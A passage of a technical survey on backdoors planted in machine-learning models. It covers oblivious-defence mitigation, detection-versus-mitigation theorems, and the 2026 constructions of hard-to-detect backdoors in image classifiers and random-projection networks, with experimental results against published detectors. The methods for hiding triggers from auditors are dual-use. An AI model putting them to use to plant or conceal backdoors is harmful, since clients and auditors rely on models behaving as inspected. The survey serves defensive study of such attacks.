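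In 2024, Shafi Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan wrote a paper on oblivious defence, which was presented at the STOC conference in June 2025. The paper starts by defining what it means to be rid of a backdoor that nobody has found. As is common in cryptography, the definition compares what the client gets with what the client would have got from someone who never had the suspect model.

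In Alam and Saalmann's version, D is the true distribution of labelled data, M is the suspect model, and A is an algorithm that can query M and draw examples from D. A is a secure mitigation for D if there is a single simulator, a program with access to D but not to M, such that three conditions hold for every sufficiently accurate M:

1. On every input x, the outputs of A and of the simulator have nearly the same distribution.
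2. A is accurate on average.
3. A costs much less than learning a new model from D.

Nobody has to run the simulator, so it can be impractically slow. Its existence shows that the attacker has almost no influence over the answer, since the same answer could have come from a program the attacker never touched. Without the third condition, a client could satisfy the definition by discarding M and training a replacement.

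The client can measure the accuracy of M on labelled examples, so does not have to take it on trust. The only security assumption is about D, which comes from nature and which the attacker cannot change.

This definition lets the attacker choose the input, unlike the game that Christiano and colleagues studied, so it covers a loan application that contains a valid signature. The tradeoff is that it guarantees only the answer a clean model would give, and a clean model can be wrong about a particular application.

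### Asking about random inputs instead

To meet this definition, Goldwasser and colleagues used random self-reducibility, an idea from the 1980s. A function has this property if anyone can compute its value at any input from its values at random inputs. For example, a linear function f modulo a whole number satisfies

f(x\*) = f(u) + f(x\* − u)

for every u. If u is uniformly random, then so is x\* − u. Suppose a program for f is wrong on 5% of inputs. The sum is then wrong at most 10% of the time, even if x\* is one of the inputs on which the program fails. Repeating this with fresh values of u and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. Researchers originally used the trick to correct buggy programs, and it works equally well when someone has chosen the bugs on purpose.

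The same approach works for polynomials. In arithmetic modulo 7, suppose the true label of an input (a, b) is

f(a, b) = a² + 3ab + 2,

and the client knows only that f has degree at most 2. The attacker's model is wrong on five of the 49 possible inputs. One of these is (2, 5), where the right answer is 1 and the model returns 4. To find the right answer at (2, 5), the client takes four steps.

1. Draw a random direction, say (1, 3), and take one, two and three steps from (2, 5). Modulo 7, this gives (3, 1), (4, 4) and (5, 0).
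2. Ask the model about these three points. If none of them is among the five bad inputs, it returns 6, 3 and 6.
3. Find the polynomial of degree at most 2 in the number of steps t that has these values. It is 1 + 2t + 3t².
4. Set t = 0 to return to (2, 5). The answer is 1.

Since the direction is random, each of the three points is uniformly random on its own, so each is bad with probability 5/49. All three are good at least 69% of the time. If the client repeats the procedure with 100 random directions, the most common answer is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. To control the answer at (2, 5), the attacker would have to spoil a large share of the lines through it, and the model would then fail an ordinary accuracy test.

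For degree d, the client queries the model at d + 1 points on each line. Alam and Saalmann show that if the model errs on at most 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs, then with probability at least ⅔ it errs on none of these points. These figures do not depend on the number of variables. A polynomial of degree 2 in 100 variables has 5,151 coefficients, but each line still takes three queries.

### From a finite field to the real numbers

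This procedure fails for real-valued inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that inputs are uniformly distributed over a bounded convex region in n dimensions, such as a ball. Equal steps along a line can leave the region, and even those that stay inside reach points that depend on x\*. An attacker who chooses x\* could therefore steer the client towards corrupted points.

Their correlated sampling lemma gives a different way to choose the points.

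1. Draw a point x uniformly from the region.
2. Extend the line from x\* through x until it reaches the boundary, and let t be its length.
3. Choose a second point x′ on this line at a random distance r′ from x\*, with probability density n·r′^(n−1)/tⁿ.

The density in step 3 makes x′ uniform over the region, like x, and both points lie on a line with x\*. Choosing x′ evenly along the line would instead put half of the second points in the half nearer x\*. When x\* is at the centre of a ball in ten dimensions, the nearer halves of all such lines make up only 1/1,024 of the volume.

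For a linear function, two points are enough. If r is the distance from x\* to x, the client extends the line back to x\* with the estimate

(1 − λ) · M(x) + λ · M(x′), where λ = r/(r − r′).

In high dimensions both points usually lie far from x\* and close to each other, so small errors grow. If r = 0.99 and r′ = 0.98, then λ is 99, and errors of 0.001 in opposite directions become an error of 0.197. The algorithm discards pairs with |λ| above 4n and takes the median of the remaining estimates, but the error can still grow by a factor of 20n.

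### Which tasks qualify

Goldwasser and colleagues proved results for three kinds of true labels. In the table, δ is the error the client will accept in the final answer, and s controls the failure probability, which falls exponentially as s grows.

| True labels are close to | Accuracy the model needs | What mitigation uses | Learning afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| a linear function of n numbers | within δ/20n on 99% of inputs | 640s queries, no labelled examples | at least on the order of n examples |
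| a polynomial of degree d | within δ/(4(80nd²)^d) on all but 1/(20d) of inputs | s(d + 1) queries, no labelled examples | n^Ω(d) examples |
| a τ-heavy function of n bits (explained below) | error rate at most (τ/12)² | polynomially many queries and examples | n^O(log n) time by the known method, for degree log₂ n |

The accuracy requirements are strict, and the true labels must follow the simple pattern just as closely as the model does. To answer within 0.1 for a linear function of 100 variables, the client needs a model within 0.00005 of the true labels on 99% of inputs. With s = 10, mitigation takes 6,400 queries and fails with probability below 0.02%. A client could fit such a function from on the order of 100 examples, so the saving matters only if n is very large or labels are expensive.

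Within the allowed error of 0.1, the attacker can still push the answer up or down. Goldwasser and colleagues' improved method removes this bias on average if the noise in the true labels is random and symmetric. It compares the model's answers with about √n · ln n labelled examples and subtracts the systematic difference. However, the proof's bound on the failure probability only drops below 1 when there are more than 10¹⁷ examples. The method may work with far fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

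For a polynomial of degree 2 in 100 variables, a final error of 0.1 requires a model accurate to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Near 1, 32-bit floating-point numbers are thousands of times coarser than that. Even a better algorithm would lose some accuracy if it had to recover the true value. For example, the polynomial 1 − ‖x‖² equals 1 at the centre of the unit ball, but in 100 dimensions it is below 0.1 on more than 99% of the ball. A model that always returns 0 is therefore nearly right whether the true function is this polynomial or the constant 0, and querying the model cannot reveal which.

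The third result concerns inputs made of bits, coded as ±1 and uniformly distributed. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some of the bits. The function is τ-heavy if every weight is either zero or at least τ in absolute value. An algorithm by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin queries the suspect model to list the parities with large weights. If the model is accurate enough, this list is almost certain to be the same whatever backdoor the model contains. The mitigator then discards the model and estimates the weights from labelled examples. Unlike the other two methods, this one produces a complete clean model that the client can keep.

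The heavy functions include decision trees of depth log₂ n, for which τ can be 2/n. These trees seem hard to learn from random examples alone, so using the suspect model saves real work. But the model has to be extremely accurate here too. For 64-bit inputs, trees of depth six and τ = 1/32, it may err on at most one input in about 147,000. Confirming this would take about 440,000 labelled examples, with no mistakes by the model.

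Mitigation has to assume some structure. If the true labels are random bits with no pattern, an answer at one input reveals nothing about any other, so querying the model is no more useful than drawing the same number of examples. Goldwasser and colleagues also cite a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman, which implies that mitigation without assumptions about the distribution of inputs cannot in general do better than learning a new model from scratch, at least for a client who can only query the model.

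### Photographs and sentences

None of these results covers an image classifier or a language model. Photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel combinations, so a random line through one consists almost entirely of visual noise. The model's accuracy on photographs implies nothing about how it labels noise, and noise has no true label to recover. Even a loan score that is close to linear would not satisfy the theorems as stated, because real ages and incomes are not uniformly distributed over a convex region.

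A version for photographs would have to turn one photograph into other images that each look like an ordinary random photograph, but whose labels together determine the original's label. Nobody has shown how to do this. Rotating or cropping the photograph does not work, because the new images are still recognisably related to it, and an attacker can corrupt all their labels together. Paraphrasing a prompt has the same weakness, because a backdoor that responds to a topic will respond to every paraphrase.

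Alam and Saalmann leave open whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way, and whether one could combine smoothing with oblivious defence. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest looking for broader families of real data with the right structure, and drawing on the model's weights, which their methods don't use. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work in practice.

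### Detection and mitigation as separate powers

Researchers have also studied whether a defender who trains the model can mitigate attacks that are impossible to detect. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, considered attackers who see an honestly trained model and then submit inputs designed to fool it. They proved that detection and mitigation are equivalent for classification. Mitigation implies detection because a defender who can work out the right label can flag any input on which the published model gives a different one.

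That argument fails for generative tasks, where an input can have many valid answers, so two answers can differ and both be right. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not. The mitigation needs far fewer examples than the original training.

In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025, revised October 2026), Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss restated this as a separation between a fixed published model and a defender who computes after seeing the input. In one of their tasks, every question has a level, and a valid answer to a question at level ℓ is itself a question at level ℓ + √ℓ or higher. Reaching a high level takes a long sequence of steps that parallel computing cannot shorten.

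1. The attacker asks the model a question and feeds each answer back in as the next question.
2. After about √S rounds, where S is the computation spent on training, the chain passes the highest level that training could have reached, and the model fails.
3. Encryption hides the level of the question, so the defender cannot flag it as unusual.

A defender who can compute after the question arrives needs only about √S further steps to answer it, and so withstands the attack.

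For classification, Gluch and colleagues proved that every learnable task has either a good defence or a single attack that fools all defenders, provided the winning side has roughly the square of the other side's resources. Gluch's earlier *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* had to allow a third possibility, that the trainer can watermark the model.

These theorems do not directly apply to the bank, because they assume that the defender trained the model and wants it to be clean. Gluch and colleagues give this as the reason their impossibility results do not contradict the 2024 mitigation theorems. The impossibility results still give a formal reason to do computation on each input as it arrives, as both smoothing and the line method do. In practice, this kind of defence has a mixed record. Gluch and colleagues cite 2022 tests by Francesco Croce and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to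 several defences that compute after seeing the input. None of these defences did better than a fixed model, and all required more computation to run.

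## 2026: Claims for ordinary pretrained image classifiers

The white-box backdoors of 2022 and 2024 need either a hidden layer that stays random or a network made of obfuscated circuits, and almost nobody distributes such models. In May 2026 two groups tried to apply the sparse PCA idea to the image classifiers that people download. Choudhary and colleagues proved a theorem about their backdoor and tested it in nine settings. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues tested a different design in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) and conjectured that it is undetectable.

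Both groups used convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate the patches to one another. Both kinds of network first turn the image into a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, called features. One or more fully connected layers then turn the features into a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Choudhary and colleagues change only these fully connected layers.

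### A clean reference made by adding noise

In the 2022 construction, the honest weights were Gaussian by design, so they followed one of the two distributions in the sparse PCA problem. Trained weights follow no distribution that anybody can write down, so the proof has nothing to compare the backdoored model with.

Choudhary and colleagues get around this by making a distribution themselves. They start from an honestly trained classifier f and add random Gaussian noise, called dither, to some columns of its last layers. A column w is the list of d weights that feeds one output. The two sides of the auditor's game are then:

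- clean reference: w + η
- backdoored model: w + η + ξs

Here η is the dither, with variance τ² in every coordinate. The secret direction s has length 1 and only k non-zero entries, and ξ is a random number with variance σ², drawn separately for each column. The trigger is a faint pattern that shifts an image's features along s. Columns with a large positive ξ respond strongly to this shift, and the attacker gives the largest ξ to the target class.

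As in 2022, the proof turns an auditor into a solver for sparse PCA detection. The solver receives one random vector for each column to be altered, multiplies it by τ, adds it to the matching column of f, and returns the auditor's verdict on the result. Plain Gaussian noise produces exactly the clean reference, while noise with extra variance θ = σ²/τ² along a hidden sparse direction produces exactly the backdoored model. The solver's advantage in telling the two kinds of noise apart therefore equals the auditor's advantage in telling the two models apart. If the classifier has several fully connected layers, the proof swaps them one at a time and adds up the advantages.

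The guarantee requires θ to be small compared with k√(log d / t), where t is the number of altered columns. Under that condition, the auditor's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider. The proof gives no rate for this decline, because it relies on the planted clique conjecture, which gives none, and subexponential-time algorithms for sparse PCA already exist.

### Whether dithered models are a fair reference

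The proof shows that the backdoored model resembles a classifier with random noise added to its last layer after training. Suppliers don't normally add this noise, so the proof does not show that the backdoored model resembles anything in a public repository.

Choudhary and colleagues hold that this doesn't matter, because they define a clean model by its behaviour alone. Under this definition, a sound detector must pass any model that does its task and has no planted trigger, however odd its weights look. If the dithered model classifies images as f does, flagging it is a false positive.

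The argument works only if the dither doesn't change f's answers, so the theorem includes a margin condition. An image's margin is the gap between its two highest scores. If the dither changes every score by less than half the margin, the highest-scoring class stays the same. The theorem assumes that nearly all images have a margin of at least some γ and that the dither changes the scores by less than γ/2.

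Choudhary and colleagues measured how often the margin was at least twice the shift in their own networks. This held on more than 99.6% of test images for the vision transformers, 97% to 99% for the convolutional network ResNet-18, and only 77% to 88% for ConvNet, a smaller convolutional network. But random noise seldom pushes scores directly towards the runner-up, and even ConvNet gave the same answer with and without dither on 97% to 99% of images.

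Because the margin condition concerns ordinary images and a backdoor acts on triggered ones, Choudhary and colleagues also tested each trigger on the dithered models. The triggers succeeded about as often as on the untouched classifiers, with average success rates less than one percentage point apart. The dithered models therefore seem to be clean in the sense the definition requires.

That answers only part of the objection. Given the hardness assumption, the theorem rules out an efficient detector that is right about every clean model. But a repository that could recognise dither could refuse every dithered model, as it could refuse obfuscated ones, and turn away hardly any honest supplier. The theorem doesn't compare the backdoored model with the untouched f, so it leaves open whether an efficient test for dither exists. Choudhary and colleagues write that a detector's advantage against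 the dithered reference carries over to f, since the two give nearly the same outputs. This doesn't hold if the detector examines weights as well as outputs.

### Accuracy and the strength of the planted signal

The nine settings pair each of three networks with each of three datasets of small photographs: CIFAR-10 (ten classes of animals and vehicles), SVHN (house-number digits) and GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign). The figures below are percentages averaged over ten runs. "Trigger success" is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's class.

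| Network and data | Accuracy of f | Accuracy, dither only | Accuracy, backdoored | Trigger success on f | Trigger success, backdoored | The same after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 74.1 | 0.3 | 99.5 | over 99 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 1.8 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 18.6 | 99.6 | over 99 |
| ConvNet, SVHN | 91.1 | 90.9 | 85.2 | 28.6 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
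| ResNet-18, SVHN | 94.3 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 0.9 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
| Transformer, SVHN | 96.9 | 96.9 | 95.5 | 0.4 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| ConvNet, GTSRB | 88.7 | 88.6 | 80.8 | 11.6 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 94.4 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 2.8 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| Transformer, GTSRB | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 1.2 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

The backdoor works, but it is unreliable on traffic signs, where the success rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 24 to 29 percentage points, though an attacker can discard the bad runs.

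The dither lowers accuracy by at most about 0.2 points, while the full backdoor lowers it by up to 9.1. Nearly all the loss therefore comes from the planted signal, which the dither is supposed to hide. On SVHN, the ten dithered ResNet-18 models used as references averaged 94.3% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the ten backdoored ones averaged 85.2% with a standard deviation of 5.2. Given these figures, a cut-off at 93.3% would flag at least eight of the ten backdoored models and none of the references, whatever the individual scores were. An auditor needs only labelled images to run this accuracy test, which distinguishes the two groups with an advantage of at least 0.8.

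The auditor needs to know what accuracy to expect, and the test would have a much smaller advantage against the transformers, which lose only 0.2 to 1.4 points of accuracy. Still, the theorem is meant to rule out any efficient test with an advantage of 0.8.

The theorem is correct, but the tested networks do not meet its condition. For ResNet-18 with ten classes, d is 512, k is 22 and t is 10, so θ should be much smaller than about 17. The ratios that Choudhary and colleagues report imply that θ was between about 9,000 and 26,000. At those values, the planted signal in a typical column is four to seven times as long as the dither, and an auditor with a copy of f could subtract f and see the signal. The other two networks also exceed the limit by a factor of hundreds.

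Choudhary and colleagues argue that the experiments are compatible with the theorem because θ/k shows no systematic increase with layer width. The condition is about growth, so it sets no exact cut-off at any fixed size. But three widths, taken from three different architectures, are too few to establish a trend. Even if the trend held, it would not show how hard detection is at a width of 512.

ResNet-18 is also hard to bring within the limit. If the attacker kept the signal unchanged, the dither would have to be at least 23 times larger. The tested dither moved the scores by up to 0.2 or 0.3 on 99% of images, so the larger one would move them by 5 or more. Certifying the reference as clean requires a margin of twice the shift, and the average margin is only 6.6 to 8.1, so the reference could no longer be certified. The transformers, with margins of 11 to 12, come closer to meeting both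 conditions. The attacker could instead make the signal 23 times weaker, but no experiment shows that the backdoor would still work.

### Existing detectors and fine-tuning

Choudhary and colleagues ran three published detectors on 90 backdoored models and 90 dithered references. All three detectors try to reconstruct a trigger. Neural Cleanse searches for one among changes to the image, FeatureRE among changes to the features, and UNICORN among changes to both.

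Their mean advantages were 0.14, 0.01 and 0.21, or 0.12 overall. Even these figures overstate what the detectors achieved, because Choudhary and colleagues took the absolute difference between the two flagging rates in each setting, so a detector gets credit for flagging more clean models than backdoored ones. Over all nine settings, Neural Cleanse flagged 30 backdoored models and 31 clean ones, and FeatureRE flagged 29 backdoored and 28 clean. Only UNICORN did noticeably better than chance, flagging 28 backdoored and 15 clean. It reached an advantage of 0.5 in two settings and was close to useless in most of the others.

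Two of the detectors this attack evades are also weak against ordinary backdoors. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports their results on 1,200 models with conventional backdoors and 210 clean ones. Neural Cleanse caught 45% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 14% of the clean ones, and FeatureRE caught 44% and wrongly flagged 13%. Their advantage, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, was therefore only about 0.3. The new backdoor does reduce that to roughly zero, but evading detectors this weak is not a demanding test.

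Yu and colleagues also built a detector that caught 97% and wrongly flagged 1%. It computes statistics of each class's weights in the final layer (such as their average and spread) and compares them with those of clean models. Its benchmark includes neither of the backdoors from May 2026. The detector would be an obvious one to try on Choudhary and colleagues' backdoor, which alters that layer in ResNet-18 and the transformers. But Yu and colleagues tuned it on conventional attacks, which might leave different traces.

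*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoor detection, describes another kind of detector, a classifier trained on the weights of many models labelled clean or poisoned. Neither group tested one. The tested models do not meet the theorem's condition, so only experiments can show how well such detectors would perform. Choudhary and colleagues consider further tests unnecessary in principle because the theorem covers every efficient detector, including any designed with full knowledge of the attack, but that reasoning applies only to models that meet the condition.

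Fine-tuning gave very uneven results. Choudhary and colleagues retrained the last layers for 20 passes over about 400 to 700 clean images, depending on the dataset. Retraining almost eliminated the backdoor in ResNet-18 on SVHN and in ConvNet on GTSRB, but barely affected the one in ConvNet on SVHN (final column of the table).

Accuracy recovers much faster than the backdoor disappears. After one pass of fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 92.9% for ResNet-18 on SVHN and from 74.1% to 79.1% for ConvNet on CIFAR-10. The trigger still worked on ConvNet more than 99% of the time, but a client who sees accuracy recover may conclude that the model is clean. A supplier could also fine-tune the model before delivery to hide the loss of accuracy. The weights would then no longer follow the distribution in the proof, so the theorem would not cover the delivered model.

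### A backdoor along a direction the network already uses

Eggen and colleagues do not use the artificial reference, so they also lack the proof that depends on it. Their attacker strengthens a direction that the network has already learned instead of hiding a random one in the weights.

1. The attacker inserts an extra fully connected layer before the output and trains the classifier normally.
2. The attacker picks two classes, such as ships and trucks, and fits a flat boundary between them in the space of the new layer's outputs. The perpendicular to this boundary points from "ship" towards "truck".
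3. After making this direction sparse, the attacker transforms the layer's weights so that their variance along it rises by θ.
4. The attacker then searches for a faint pattern that moves pictures of ships along the direction.

Some evidence from ordinary backdoors suggests that a single direction largely controls the hidden behaviour. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) found such a direction in each backdoored transformer they studied. Removing it from the weights cut the triggers' average success rate from 98% to 7%, with almost no loss of accuracy. They needed to know the trigger to find the direction, so the method helps explain a backdoor but is not a defence.

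Eggen and colleagues assume that a strong auditor knows θ and can estimate the learned direction, since it comes from the boundary between two of the model's own classes. The 2022 argument does not apply here because it requires a random direction in Gaussian weights. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that, for some choice of settings, no practical test could distinguish the altered weights from ordinary trained ones with useful success. They reason that training also produces strong directions in the weights, so a planted one may look like another learned feature.

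Nobody has proved this conjecture, as Eggen and colleagues acknowledge. They also have no rule for how small θ must be. They use θ = 0.1 in their main experiments. Common ways of initialising a 512-by-512 layer give its weights a variance between about 0.0007 and 0.004. If the short training that followed left the variance in that range, the attack multiplied it by roughly 25 to 150 along the chosen direction. An increase that large should stand out in a list of the layer's strongest directions, so the conjecture depends heavily on honest training producing directions just as strong. In their account of the two papers, Bogdanov and colleagues credit Choudhary and colleagues with a computational result and Eggen and colleagues with empirical robustness.

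Eggen and colleagues tested ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images, using 16 pairs of classes. On average, the trigger succeeded 93% of the time on the modified model, but it also succeeded 53% of the time on the unmodified one. The table gives the percentages for some of the pairs.

| Network | From → to | Same trigger, unmodified model | Backdoored model |
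|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ship → truck | 33 | 93 |
| ResNet-18 | basophil → eosinophil (blood cells) | 19 | 96 |
| ResNet-18 | mole → vascular lesion | 89 | 95 |
| Transformer | basophil → eosinophil | 0 | 89 |
| Transformer | car → truck | 91 | 95 |
| Transformer | fat tissue → background | 96 | 100 |

The backdoor's contribution is the difference between the last two columns. It is large for the blood cells and for ships, but in five of the 16 pairs the trigger already succeeded on the unmodified model at least 80% of the time, so in those cases it is mostly an ordinary adversarial example. The comparison may overstate the backdoor's contribution, because the attacker optimised the trigger on the backdoored model, and a trigger optimised on the unmodified model might succeed on it more often. In the other paper's nine settings, the trigger succeeded on the unmodified classifier at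 most 29% of the time, and usually less than 3%.

Accuracy fell by at most three points in the transformers and by up to nine in ResNet-18. The loss depends on θ. On the blood cell dataset, ResNet-18 lost no measurable accuracy at θ = 0.025, and the trigger succeeded 88% of the time. At θ = 0.01 the success rate was 24%, little higher than the 19% on the unmodified model. For this model and dataset, an attacker can therefore choose a θ well below 0.1 at which the trigger still works and an accuracy test would miss the backdoor. It is unknown whether 0.025 is small enough to escape an inspection of the weights.

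Eggen and colleagues tried seven defences. Neural Cleanse did not identify the target class in any of the 16 cases, but it looks for a change that works on all images, and this trigger only has to work on one class. The detector SmoothInv gave high scores to other classes as well as the target. Five passes of fine-tuning did not reliably remove the backdoor, either alone or after pruning, which deletes less important parts of the network.

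The remaining defences were pruning by itself, clipping large weights and adding noise to the weights, each limited to about five points of lost accuracy. Afterwards the trigger still succeeded between 35% and 100% of the time. Eggen and colleagues count this as resistance, but the trigger's success rate on the unmodified model is a better baseline than zero. In ResNet-18, clipping reduced the success rate from 90% to 54% for one pair of blood cell types, compared with 49% on the unmodified model, and from 88% to 35% for one pair of tissue types, compared with 27%. In both cases clipping removed most of what the backdoor had added, leaving largely the vulnerability that a classifier without the backdoor also has. For ships and trucks, clipping had no effect, and the trigger still succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 33% on the unmodified model.

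## 2026: Backdoors that leave no statistical trace

The backdoors described so far are hidden only from auditors with limited computing time. An auditor who could search for long enough would find the stripes in the Fourier-feature weights, for example. In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues published a backdoor for deep networks that no amount of computing can reliably detect, because backdoored and honest models have nearly the same distribution. Whoever holds the key can take any input and produce a second one, far from the first, that gets almost the same output, whereas Snoogle's key turns a refusal into an approval.

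### Ignoring a change that should matter

Ordinary adversarial examples exploit a model's sensitivity to changes it should ignore. Invariance-based adversarial examples exploit the opposite failure, in which the model keeps its answer after a change that should alter it. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples make models more vulnerable to invariance-based ones. Some models were provably robust to small changes, so they kept their answer even when such a change led human labellers to assign the image to a different class.

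Bogdanov and colleagues use a purely geometric version of the idea. Two different inputs collide if the model's outputs on them are closer than some small distance δ. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues call such pairs semantic collisions, but the definition doesn't require a person to see any difference in meaning between them.

Collisions could do harm in a system that recognises banned pictures by their embeddings, the lists of numbers a model computes to represent each picture. Someone who can produce collisions could make a heavily altered picture that still matches a banned one.

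### Three constraints on the network

The theorem covers networks that meet three conditions.

1. The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a matrix A with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n. The entries of A are independent standard Gaussian numbers, and training never changes them.
2. The later layers roughly preserve distances. If two points are a distance r apart when they enter these layers, they are between αr and βr apart when they leave, for fixed positive α and β.
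3. The inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The first condition dates back to 1984, when William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss showed that random projections of this kind approximately preserve the distances within any modest set of points. The projections can therefore shorten data with little computation, but the guarantee applies only to points chosen without looking at the matrix.

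Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* why the inputs have to be bounded whole numbers. A matrix with more columns than rows always sends some non-zero vectors v to zero, and anyone can compute one. Adding v to an input leaves the output unchanged. Limiting the size of v doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can scale v down, and neither does requiring v to consist of whole numbers, because the attacker can scale v up. Finding a suitable v becomes hard only when both restrictions apply.

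The second condition excludes most networks in use. An ordinary ReLU turns every negative number into zero, which can give two different points the same output, so Bogdanov and colleagues use a "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor such as 0.01. No layer after the first can be narrower than the one before it, so the network has to output an embedding of at least m numbers rather than ten class scores or a yes-or-no decision on a loan.

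Only the proof that outsiders cannot find collisions needs this condition. If the later layers could merge distant points, outsiders might find collisions there. The proof that the backdoor is undetectable works for any later layers.

### Planting a vector that the first layer ignores

The key is a vector z with n entries, each +1 or −1, for which every entry of Az is almost zero. Adding z to an input x gives A(x + z) = Ax + Az, which is almost Ax, so the later layers receive nearly the same numbers and return nearly the same output.

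With a single row, finding such a vector is the number partitioning problem of splitting a list of random numbers into two groups with almost equal sums. For n numbers, the best split typically has a difference of around 2⁻ⁿ. The best known efficient method, which Narendra Karmarkar and Richard Karp published in 1982, only achieves a difference of about 2^(−c·log² n) for some constant c. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan proved in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (2025) that no efficient method can do much better if certain lattice problems are hard enough.

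The attacker avoids this problem by choosing the split first and then drawing numbers to fit it.

1. Choose z by flipping n fair coins.
2. For each row, draw a target b from a tiny interval around zero, with |b| at most κ√n. The number κ sets how strong the backdoor is.
3. Draw an ordinary Gaussian row g and shift it along z until its inner product with z is exactly b. The new row is g − ((⟨g, z⟩ − b)/n) · z.

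For example, take g = (1.1, −0.5, 0.6, 0.6), z = (+1, −1, +1, −1) and b = 0. The inner product ⟨g, z⟩ is 1.6, so each entry moves by 0.4, and the new row is (0.7, −0.1, 0.2, 1.0). Its inner product with z is 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.2 − 1.0 = 0.

The changes are much smaller in longer rows. With n = 10,000, a typical weight moves by about 0.01, compared with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that m = 100 and κ = 2⁻⁹⁹. If A were honest, the entries of Az for a randomly chosen z would be about 100 in size, but in the planted matrix no entry of Az exceeds 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸. The attacker then trains the rest of the network exactly as an honest supplier would.

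### Why the planted matrix is nearly Gaussian

The attacker's matrix is not exactly Gaussian. Its probability density at A is the Gaussian density multiplied by a constant and by N(A), the number of ±1 vectors that A maps to within κ√n of zero in every entry. If two matrices have the same Gaussian density but one has twice as many of these vectors, that one is compatible with twice as many choices of z, so the attacker is twice as likely to produce it.

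The attack is therefore hard to detect only if nearly all Gaussian matrices have about the same number of these vectors. The average number is 2ⁿqᵐ, where q ≈ 0.8κ is the chance that one row gives a small enough result for a fixed vector. In the example, the average is about 10²⁰.

To show that N(A) rarely strays far from its average, Bogdanov and colleagues compare pairs of vectors. Let ρ be the share of entries on which two ±1 vectors agree minus the share on which they differ. If one vector satisfies the condition for a given row, the other is more likely to satisfy it too, by a factor of at most 1/√(1 − ρ²). For m rows the factor is about 1 + mρ²/2. Two random vectors agree on about half their entries, and ρ² averages 1/n, so the variance of N(A) is about m/2n times the square of its average. In the example, N(A) typically varies by about 7% from one matrix to another. Most of this variation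 is the sum of very small contributions from a great many pairs of vectors that are almost at right angles.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that, when m is large but much smaller than n, the total variation distance between the planted and honest matrices is at most on the order of √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. The attacker and the honest supplier apply the same procedure to their matrices when training the rest of the network, so training cannot increase this distance, and the bound also holds for the finished models, with all their weights.

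The bound cannot be much lower, because a simple sum-of-squares test achieves an advantage of that order. The same test works against the 2022 ReLU backdoor, but here a low total is suspicious. Planting almost removes each row's component along z, which reduces the expected total by m. In the example, the total averages 1,000,000 for an honest matrix and 999,900 for a planted one, but it varies by about 1,400 in both cases, so the advantage is only about 0.03.

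An advantage this large is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. If a supplier planted a fresh backdoor in each of 1,800 models of this size, their combined total would be about three standard deviations too low. For any single model, the theorem is stronger than those in the earlier sections, because it holds against every possible auditor and requires no unproved assumption.

The clean reference is also more natural than obfuscated networks or classifiers with added dither, because it consists of the models that honest training would produce, though only for an unusual architecture. Bogdanov and colleagues expect the result to extend to other random matrices that shorten their input, but they haven't proved it.

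### What the trainer knows

An honest model of this kind also contains vectors that barely change the first layer's output. In the example, the honest and backdoored models each have about 10²⁰ of them. The attacker's vector is equally likely to be any one of those in the backdoored matrix. Even an auditor who could list them all would not know which one the attacker had planted, or whether anyone had planted one.

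The backdoor is therefore something the trainer knows. An honest supplier and a dishonest one could deliver the same file, and only the dishonest one would hold a vector z that works for it. Inspecting the model cannot then establish guilt, so an investigator would need other evidence, such as a copy of z on the supplier's computers or a record of how it generated the random numbers. The client's logs might also help, because an input and its altered copy together reveal the key, as with the Fourier-feature backdoor.

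The value of the secret does rest on the assumption that standard lattice problems are hard. Known efficient algorithms find vectors with κ around √(m/n), or 0.1 in the example, compared with 2⁻⁹⁹ for the planted vector. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, and then Bogdanov and colleagues in the 2025 paper, showed that finding much better vectors would solve standard lattice problems. If those problems turned out to be easy, the backdoored models would still look like honest ones, but outsiders might be able to find such vectors too.

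### How much the key is worth

To measure how much the key gives its holder, Bogdanov and colleagues define the strength of a backdoor as a ratio:

strength = (smallest output distance that an efficient outsider can achieve for any pair of inputs) / (largest output distance between x and x + z for any input x).

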